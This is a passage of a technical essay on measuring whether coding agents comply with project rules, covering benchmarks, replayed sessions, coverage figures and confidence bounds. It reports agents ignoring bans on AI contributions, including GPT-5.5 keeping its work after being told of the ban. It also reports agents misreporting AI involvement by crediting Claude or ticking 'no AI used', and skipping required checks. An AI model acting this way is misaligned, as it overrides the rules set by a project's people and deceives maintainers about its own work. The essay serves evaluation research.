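*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) planted violations to study whether cheaper coding agents can repair them when given outside feedback. The study used copies of ten well-known open-source projects and 30 merge requests, ten of them new and the rest from an earlier study by the same author. Each merge request added a small, plausible feature in the project's own style. Five were correct, 20 contained one defect each, and the other five contained 11 defects in total, placed in separate files so that no single edit could fix two by accident.

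Only three of the twenty single defects were visible from the code alone, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. Eight broke a project convention, for example by printing to the console from service code. Nine broke a rule about the project's architecture or process, such as a requirement that every command have its own test.

Before opening each merge request, the researcher specified a test for the planted defect and confirmed that it found the defect in the new version of the code but not in the original. This check guards against one fault in the scripts that Voria and colleagues used, which could report an old violation as new. The check proves less when the defect is in a newly added file, because the original version has no such file. A better control in that case is the same merge request with only the defect removed.

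Planted violations can show whether a check still finds a known breach among thousands of lines of real code. They are less informative about false alarms. A check that raised none on the five correct merge requests could still raise one on up to 45% of such requests (95% confidence bound). Planted violations also can't show how often assistants break the rule, because a person put them there, and they include only the kinds of breach that person thought of.

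### Giving assistants real issues under real rules

Letting an assistant do the work removes that last limitation. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* did this with the rules that open-source communities have written about AI contributions. The researchers collected 455 rules from 102 communities and built RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark of 106 issues from 49 repositories. Each issue tests one of four kinds of rule:

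- **Refuse:** the project accepts no AI contributions.
- **Disclose:** the contributor must say that AI helped.
- **Verify:** the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- **Hand off:** a human must do a particular step.

The researchers scanned about 16,200 issues closed within 180 days of a cutoff date. They kept a defect only if it was simple and self-contained, and if the exact text of the rule was already in the repository before the fix. This avoids judging work against a rule added later, a common problem with merge requests.

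The researchers started an empty repository and copied in only an old version of the code and the history before it. Returning the original repository to that version would have left the fix in its Git history, where one command can reveal it. Agents could use the internet, but a run didn't count if the agent retrieved the fix.

Each agent had to commit its changes and fill in a description for a merge request. It worked under three conditions: with the repository unchanged, with a one-sentence reminder in AGENTS.md that the project had an AI policy, or with the rule quoted there. For 19 of the 106 issues, the harness loaded the rule automatically, so agents worked on those only in the unchanged repository. That makes 280 runs per agent. When an agent broke the rule in the unchanged repository, it received one message naming the rule and asking it to correct the work.

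The table shows the percentage of valid runs that complied. The feedback rows also count the runs that had complied without feedback.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Reminder | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | Rule quoted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | Feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
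| Disclose | Unchanged | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| | Reminder | 14 | 31 | 60 | 37 |
| | Rule quoted | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| | Feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Verify | Unchanged | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| | Reminder | 48 | 8 | 84 | 46 |
| | Rule quoted | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| | Feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Hand off | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Feedback | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's abstract, reminders, quotations and feedback all improved both disclosure and verification. The table only partly supports this. Quoting the rule raised disclosure for three of the four agents, but reminders and quotations had little effect on verification, which improved only after feedback.

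GPT-5.5's 92% on verification is also weak evidence of obedience, because the agent usually runs the tests whether or not a project requires it. In 242 of the 248 breaches in unchanged repositories, the agent had never opened the file containing the rule, and agents rarely opened such files in any run. The researchers conclude that agents differ in this condition because of their habits.

The results for banned contributions are the most striking, but they need careful interpretation. The researchers counted the commits and the description as a submission, although nothing left the sandbox. Preparing a fix for the user is arguably different from submitting it to the project. This objection is weaker after feedback, when the agent had been told that the project bans AI contributions and asked to withdraw its work. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 such cases, though 0 withdrawals out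 of 30 is still compatible with a true withdrawal rate of up to 11.6%. The figures for the hand-off rules are even less precise, because each agent had only nine or ten valid runs.

GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without contributing anything, but its trajectories showed that it had failed to solve the issue or given up. A check for missing contributions alone would have passed these runs as refusals. The judge therefore counted a refusal only if the agent said it was declining because of the project's policy.

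The runs also produced breaches that someone writing a fixture might not think of. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes disclosed that AI had done the work but attributed it to Claude. In other cases, agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. A script that checks only for a disclosure would pass the false attributions. After reading a few such trajectories, an evaluator can write fixtures that test for these breaches.

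RepoComplianceBench covers only rules about AI contributions and only simple issues. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* tests a wider range, with executable checks for 823 policies from the documentation of 12 repositories. Nearly half of the violations it found occurred during the work, so the trajectory is again needed to detect them. But in both benchmarks the agent works alone from a fixed request, so neither can show how an agent responds when a developer changes a rule partway through a session.

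### Replaying a developer's session

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned recorded sessions into tasks for new assistants, keeping 109 of 11,260 sessions (0.97%). Each session had to include several user messages, change code in a public repository, and produce a result that could be tested locally. The study removed sessions in which the user had written most of the final change, and those whose main purpose depended on something outside the repository, such as a deployment or private credentials. These requirements are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude much of the mixed authorship and actions outside the repository that make live work hard to evaluate.

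The new assistant receives the repository as it was and the user's opening request. After each turn, a simulated user stays silent or sends a message, depending on whether the assistant's work has met conditions taken from the recording. A language model then scores the final repository against goals fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of runs, the highest share among seven models, and needed the least correction. The score measures whether the assistant did what the user wanted, so it combines adherence to some constraints with completion of the task.

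Wu and colleagues also scored the code changes they could extract from the original sessions, and only 73 of 93 passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as finding the root cause before editing or explaining the change to the user. The scorer checked for these in the final repository, where they leave no trace, so it also marked them unmet for every assistant, including any that had met them. Each new run has a trajectory, which an evaluator measuring constraints could give to the judge for those goals.

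Simulating the user is harder. A developer who wrote "don't commit yet" was reacting to a premature commit, and the message makes no sense to an assistant that hasn't made one. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested whether simulated users respond to an assistant's actions as the real users would. They identified actions that users had objected to in 89 recorded sessions, then instructed one assistant to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. If the simulated user behaves like the real one, the assistant that avoids the actions should finish with a better combination of goals met and messages needed.

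With the SWE-Together simulator, the assistant that avoided the actions won 55.6% of comparisons, a result that chance could explain. When the new assistant departed from the recording, this simulator often had no suitable message to send. In 96.1% of its replays, it failed at least once to step in where the real user had. Kim and colleagues' simulator works from the user's goals and reasons instead of a script of messages, and it raised the win rate to 66.3%. That is better than chance but far from reliable, and Kim and colleagues were testing their own simulator.

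In 52.2% of replays, the simulator asked for work that the real user had never requested. It also treats anything the real user didn't object to as acceptable, so it may not object when a new assistant breaks a rule that the original one kept. Replays can put an assistant through a realistic series of requests, but separate checks on the trajectory, rather than a count of the simulated user's complaints, should determine whether the assistant kept to the constraints.

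### Learning from recorded sessions

A recorded session has a real developer, real instructions and a full log. In 58.9% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions, the user wrote more than 1% of the committed code, and often all of it, which gives a sense of how much a real developer adds compared with a replay. The log helps an evaluator tell the assistant's edits from the user's, which the finished merge request can't do.

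Collections of sessions can also change over time. An early description of SWE-chat, the dataset by Baumann and colleagues, reported that 44% of agents' code survived into commits, a figure that Tang and colleagues cite. In the September 2026 version, which has about three times as many sessions, the share is 59.4%. Developers may have begun to keep more of the code, or the newer sessions may come from different developers. Evaluators who test a check on such a collection need to save the exact version they used so that they can interpret later changes in the score.

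Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 sessions is the largest source of evidence on broken constraints in real sessions. It combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers exported with another logging tool. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected almost half because the quoted evidence didn't support them. Two human reviewers then judged 93% of a sample of the remaining 16,118 to be genuine.

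The study's headline figure, 38.33%, is the share of episodes that involved a broken constraint, not the share of sessions. There were about 6,200 such episodes, or three for every ten sessions. Because one session can contain several, at most 30% of sessions had a broken constraint that the study detected. The share of episodes also depends on how developers work: it was 49.49% for assistants run from the command line and 32.26% for those built into a code editor, although the editor sessions had more episodes of all kinds per user message.

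Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to the assistant losing earlier context, but this is weak evidence that forgetting is rare, because they could rarely tell why an assistant had broken a rule. Their most common cause, a failure to follow an instruction the assistant had clearly received, is a residual category, and they couldn't determine the cause of a further 26.85% of episodes. They also shortened the assistant's long turns before analysis, to as little as 500 characters in very long sessions. The 4.30% figure therefore doesn't clearly conflict with the decline found in long test sessions.

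These episodes are most useful to an evaluator as natural breaches for testing whether a check catches ones that look different from planted breaches. The result may overstate how well the check works, because developers tend to notice obvious breaches, and a check may catch those more easily too. Sessions without complaints can't simply be counted as cases where the assistant kept to the constraints. Some contain unreported breaches, so somebody has to read a sample of them.

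### Running an assistant alongside live work

A recorded session shows only what one assistant did. To test another assistant on the same kind of work, an evaluator can run it in parallel. When a developer starts on an issue, the evaluator copies the repository, gives the second assistant the same request and context files, and records what it does. The copy has no credentials for pushing or deploying code, and nothing the second assistant writes goes into the project.

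This method uses current code and rules, including vague and outdated rules. The evaluator chooses the issues before anyone knows how they will turn out, so work that the developer later abandons stays in the sample. The evaluator knows that the assistant wrote the code, and can run several assistants on the same issue or one assistant several times.

The weak point is that the developer's later messages respond to work the parallel assistant didn't do. In the refund session, the evaluator could pass on the permission to add the decimal package, but the request to fix the missing cent would make no sense if the parallel assistant had rounded correctly. The evaluator can limit the comparison to the first turn or use a simulated user, which has its own problems. Nobody reviews the parallel assistant's output, so the evaluator has to find the breaches. If the assistant tries to push its changes,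 the log records a failed attempt but not what would have happened had the push succeeded.

Good conduct in these runs may justify letting the assistant do a little more. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, and does not count evidence from one class as evidence for another. A hundred clean refund patches would then support letting the assistant edit the refunds folder, but not letting it deploy the service.

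### Measuring the gap

None of these methods measures directly how much worse a check performs on live cases than on fixtures. For that, the evaluator needs live cases with trustworthy labels:

1. Define a live case as one rule and one merge request (or turn) in which the rule could have been kept or broken. Choose the repositories and the period before looking at any verdicts.
2. Draw cases at random. Two people label each one independently as kept, broken or undecidable, without seeing the check's verdict, and then settle their disagreements.
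3. Run the same version of the check on these cases and on the fixtures.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each set, and compare them separately.

The reviewers should have the trajectory wherever one exists, because without it they won't be able to decide many cases about conduct. The share they can't decide is worth reporting, since the check will return a verdict on those cases too. The fixture and live sets should cover the same rules in similar proportions. Otherwise, a difference between them may only mean that the live rules are harder to check.

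Comparing overall agreement would hide the gap or even reverse it. Suppose a check correctly passes 99% of compliant cases (its sensitivity) and catches 60% of breaches (its specificity). It agrees with the labels on 79.5% of balanced fixtures, but on 98.2% of live cases if 2% of those are breaches. The check appears to do far better on live work, although its error rates are the same in both settings.

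Evaluators can also use the separate figures to decide what to repair. If sensitivity is 95% on fixtures and 80% on live cases, the check is raising false alarms on something the fixtures lack, such as old violations or generated files. Comparing the code before and after the change may fix that. If specificity falls instead, assistants are breaking the rule in ways the fixtures don't cover, and the check needs to recognize more of them. Corrections to a constraint rate should use the live error rates. If live sensitivity is 90% but the correction assumes 95%, a true rate of 98% comes out as about 93%, even with a specificity of 95% in both sets.

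Measuring specificity takes many labeled cases because only those that break a constraint count toward it. Jarmak gives the example of a random sample of 100 cases containing two defects, where missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 1,000 labeled cases and 20 breaches, a check that caught 19 would have a measured specificity of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 99%. The interval should be wider if many of the cases come from the same few repositories.

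The breaches a check misses are among its "kept" verdicts, so labeling more of its alarms won't help much in finding them. Suppose a check has examined 10,000 live cases and returned "kept" for 9,320, including ten real breaches. A random sample of 800 of these verdicts would probably contain only one of the ten. The evaluator can first run a second judge on the 9,320 cases, with instructions to mark anything doubtful. If it marks 1,400, including all ten breaches, a random sample of 800 marked cases would contain about six. The evaluator still has to label some unmarked cases, in case the check and the judge miss the same breaches, and weight each group by its real size.

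Each breach that the check missed can become a new fixture, with its surroundings intact. Once the author revises the check to catch these breaches, they no longer show how it performs on unfamiliar cases, so the next measurement needs a new random sample.

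## What a coverage figure says about reliability

A random sample can show how well a check performs on the cases it examines, but evaluators have no check for some rules and leave some sessions unread. They usually report how much they examined as *coverage*, a percentage of some stated total. Coverage of 100% means only that they examined everything in that total, and the assistant may still have broken a rule.

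*Silent Success* (2026) examines nine cases in which somebody drew a stronger conclusion than the evidence allowed. In one, a release gate (a set of checks that software must pass before release) approved a release based on checks it had never run. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the mistake. The paper notes that existing evaluation methods test a claim on whatever cases they are given, without checking that those are the cases the claim is about. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the cases counted in a coverage figure's denominator match the claim the figure supports.

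### Four figures with the same name

Suppose the tests run all 120 executable lines in the refunds folder. Each kind of coverage in the table can then reach 100% even if the assistant breaks a rule.

| Figure | What it counts | Denominator | A broken rule at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check coverage | Rules with a check or judge | All rules on the evaluator's list | The check for the reproduction rule accepts any new test in turn five, so it passes trajectory B |
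| Opportunity coverage | Rules with at least one opportunity | All rules on the list, or only those with a check | The test rule applies at five commits, and the assistant skips the tests before the third |
| Session coverage | Sessions or merge requests examined | All sessions or merge requests in a stated period | The evaluator reads every merge request, but B's doesn't show that the fix came before the test |
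| Code coverage | Lines or branches that the tests run | All executable lines or branches | The tests run all 120 lines of B's patch, and B has still broken two rules |

Even an honest evaluator can choose between several denominators when calculating coverage. Voria and colleagues obtained a script for 4,123 rules, which is 62.9% of observable rules, 47.2% of explicit and actionable rules, and 27.7% of all candidate instructions. Dropping difficult rules from the list raises check coverage without improving the checks.

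The 6,541 commits in the study are 30.4% of the original 21,513, but 76.1% of the 8,600 that have a matching context file. The second percentage is more useful for judging compliance, because a commit without a context file has no written project rules to break.

### Bounds when most rules have no verdict

Half of the rules with a script (49.8%) met an applicable commit. Voria and colleagues therefore have verdicts for 2,053 of the 6,552 observable rules, or 31.3%, and average compliance with those rules was 59.8%. Even if every script were right, the study wouldn't limit compliance with the other 68.7%, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. For all observable rules together, this gives

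lowest average = 0.313 × 0.598 = 0.187

highest average = 0.187 + 0.687 = 0.874

Average compliance could be anywhere from about 19% to 87%. The width of the range equals the share of rules without a verdict, so checking more commits against the same 2,053 rules would not narrow it.

Faulty scripts widen the range further. Of the 94 scripts reviewed, 28.7% implemented the rule incorrectly. If the same share of the 2,053 rules had completely wrong scores, the average across all 2,053 could be anywhere from 31% to 89%, and the range for all observable rules would be about 10% to 96%.

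The missing rules include 2,070 that had a script but never applied to a commit. Assistants neither kept nor broke these rules in the data, so including them means asking what assistants would have done. An evaluator who wants to know only what happened can leave them out. If about half of the 2,429 rules without a script applied to at least one commit, as about half of the rules with a script did, the study covered roughly 63% of all rules that applied. Average compliance with all the rules that applied would then be between about 38% and 75%, again assuming the scripts are correct.

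Reducing the range to a single figure requires an assumption about the missing rules. The simplest is that their average compliance equals that of the evaluated rules. A weaker assumption is that the two averages match within each category, such as testing or documentation. Weighting the category averages by the number of observable rules in each gives 59.4%, almost the same as the original 59.8%, so the uneven mix of categories hardly affects the overall average.

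The rules without a script may differ from the evaluated ones within each category, so we can't assume they are a random sample. Of these 2,429 rules, 1,392 failed because no script passed enough fixtures, and 997 because no second script agreed with the best one. Some of them may be ambiguous, and an assistant could misread them for the same reason the script-writing model did.

Other rules are missing because agents rarely changed the relevant files. The model produced an acceptable script for 75.6% of the rules on configuration and environment, the highest rate among the larger categories, but only 36.8% of those scripts applied to any commit. Agents may do better or worse on files they seldom change, and the study can't show which.

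The overall average of 59.8% is especially uninformative for small categories. Voria and colleagues evaluated 18 of the 99 observable security rules and found average compliance of 58.6%. Depending on the other 81 rules, average compliance across all 99 could be anywhere from 11% to 92%, so a developer who cares mainly about security learns very little from the overall average.

An evaluator can narrow the range by justifying a limit on how far average compliance with the missing rules could be from the 59.8%. If that limit is 20 points, the overall average lies between 46% and 74%. It would be better to measure compliance with 100 of the missing rules, chosen at random. This would estimate the overall average to within about 7 points, apart from errors in the existing scripts. For rules that have no script, a person could judge compliance from the commits, but rules that did not apply to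 any commit would need test sessions that create situations where they do.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose an evaluator has examined 300 opportunities and found no breach. Let p be the chance that the assistant breaks a rule at any one opportunity. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of a clean record over n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

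(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 opportunities, the bound is 0.99%. A good shortcut is 3/n, which gives 1%.

Even a 1% breach rate makes at least one breach likely over a long session. With 100 opportunities, the chance would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Sessions of this size are realistic, since those in MTAC-IFBench average 91 constraint verdicts each.

| Clean opportunities | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Chance of a breach in 100 opportunities at that rate |
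|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The assistant's true breach rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so the last column isn't a prediction. But after 300 opportunities without a breach, the evaluator still can't rule out that the assistant breaks a rule in most long sessions.

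The calculation also assumes that the check catches every breach. If it catches only three-quarters of them, the upper bound on the breach rate after 300 opportunities without an alarm is about 1.3%. The opportunities must also resemble the ones the claim is about, so finding no breaches of the folder rule is no evidence about whether the assistant keeps to the reproduction rule.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the 300 opportunities come from three sessions of 100. In the extreme case, the assistant either takes in the rule at the start of a session and keeps it throughout, or misses it and breaks it every time. The evaluator then has three independent observations instead of 300, and the upper bound on the breach rate per opportunity rises from 1% to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

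Most real sessions will fall in between. If opportunities in the same session have a correlation of 0.1, the approximation gives an effective number of about 28 verdicts instead of 300, and an upper bound of roughly 10%. If the 300 opportunities came from 30 sessions of ten, the effective number would be about 158 and the bound about 2%.

Counting sessions is a simpler way to support a claim about whole sessions. If three sessions of 100 opportunities each contain no breach, the upper bound on the chance that a similar session contains one is 63%, however closely the opportunities within a session are related. An all-constraints rate of 100% over 59 sessions would lower that bound to 5%. Both bounds require the sessions to be independent of one another.

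### Whether higher code coverage finds more bugs

Of the four figures, only code coverage has a long research history. That research is about finding bugs, so it is relevant to whether an assistant's code works, not whether the assistant followed instructions.

*Line coverage* counts the lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* counts the decision outcomes that they reach, such as accepting or rejecting a refund. Both count code that runs, even if no test checks its result. A test that calls the refund function and ignores the result covers the same lines as one that compares it with the correct amount.

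*Mutation testing* measures how well tests detect mistakes. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the tests on the altered version, called a *mutant*. If a test fails, it has *killed* the mutant. For example, if the refund code rejects refunds that total more than the original charge, the tool might make it also reject refunds that total exactly that amount. Many tests may run the changed line, but only a test that refunds the exact charge would kill this mutant.

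Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, applied this method to five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the programs' own test suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, and compared each set's coverage with the share of mutants it killed.

When the researchers ignored the size of the test sets, the rank correlation between coverage and mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five programs. (It would be 1 if sets with higher coverage always killed more mutants.) But larger sets tend to cover more code and kill more mutants. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was generally moderate, and it was low when they counted only mutants in code that the tests had run. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding code that needs more tests, but that high coverage doesn't show that the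 tests are effective.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues against comparing random test sets of equal size. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, not to reach a particular number of tests. Coverage and size are also so closely related that holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with bug detection. Chen and colleagues built test sets for 231 real bugs, and the sets with higher coverage were both larger and more likely to detect the bug.

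This objection limits the 2014 result but doesn't overturn its practical conclusion. A developer who writes tests for uncovered code may well find more bugs, even if coverage is a poor way to rank random test sets of equal size. But that doesn't mean a program with high coverage has few bugs. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) found several files with 100% coverage and multiple defects, and coverage accounted for only 3–4% of the variation in defects.

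Studies of real bugs also find different results depending on what they measure. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes work by Kochhar and colleagues in which coverage had a moderate correlation with test effectiveness in one system and a strong one in another. But across projects, coverage had no significant correlation with the number of bugs found after release.

Tests written by language models add a further problem, because the model usually reads the code before it writes the tests. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied tests that eleven models wrote for 318 pieces of Java code. Each model wrote tests for a version of the code with a real bug and for a corrected version. Two of the models were run both with and without reasoning.

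When working from the corrected code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage tended to catch more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Mutation scores predicted bug detection equally well. These comparisons have only 13 data points, one per model configuration. Within a single model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2, so coverage was more useful for comparing models than for judging one model's tests.

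When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison. A model can mistake a bug for intended behavior and write a test that requires it. In one example, the buggy code treated two pieces of text with the same contents as different because the program stored them in different forms, and the model wrote a test that required this result.

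The same could happen in turn five of the refund session if an assistant read the faulty rounding code and wrote a test that expects one cent to remain. That test would run every relevant line and pass, and it would fail only after somebody fixed the bug. The reproduction rule helps prevent this.

### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also be wrong even when people have reviewed every problem in a benchmark. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem, and OpenAI kept 500, all with tests, for the final set.

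OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit published in February 2026. It covered the 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team verified any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138:

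- **Too narrow (35.5%):** the tests require a particular implementation and reject other correct ones. In one case, they import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions.
- **Too wide (18.8%):** the tests require something outside the description. In one case, they cover three separate issues, while the description covers only one.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

Narrow tests have the same fault as Voria and colleagues' scripts that treated an example as the rule.

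The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of all 500. If nothing were known about the other 362, the flawed share could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%. The share of problems with tests that reject correct solutions is probably nearer the lower figure, since o3 consistently passed the tests for the problems outside the audit. Some of those tests may accept wrong solutions, which an audit of the model's failures wouldn't reveal.

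OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, which is evidence that the models had seen these in training. Prior exposure can raise scores, while narrow and wide tests lower them, so the net error is unclear. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too.

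### What to report beside a coverage figure

A reader needs the counts behind each percentage to see what the evaluator left out. The table shows the lines an evaluation report should include, filled in for the two refund sessions. It counts verdicts turn by turn and assumes that the tests run 38 of the 40 branches in the refunds folder.

The upper bounds apply to each assistant separately, because a clean record for one is no evidence about the other. The bounds are very high because each assistant completed only one session.

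| Line | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Claim | What each assistant did in its one session; no claim about other sessions |
| Evidence | Full trajectories, with the diff and package list after each turn |
| Check coverage | 5 of 5 rules: scripts for folder, dependency and test; judges for reproduction and reporting |
| Rules left out, with reasons | None; the dependency rule changes in turn four, and each version has its own check |
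| Opportunity coverage | 5 of 5 rules in each session |
| Opportunities per session | 17: five each for folder, dependency and test; one each for reproduction and reporting |
| Session coverage | 2 of 2 sessions, both invented as examples, so not a random sample |
| Code coverage | 120 of 120 lines and 38 of 40 branches in the refunds folder |
| Verdicts of "kept" | A: 17 of 17; B: 15 of 17 |
| Undecided cases | None |
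| Breaches | A: none; B: reproduction in turn five and reporting in turn six |
| 95% upper bound for each rule with five clean opportunities | 45% per opportunity if they are independent; 95% per session, from one clean session |
| Error rates of the checks and judges | Not measured |
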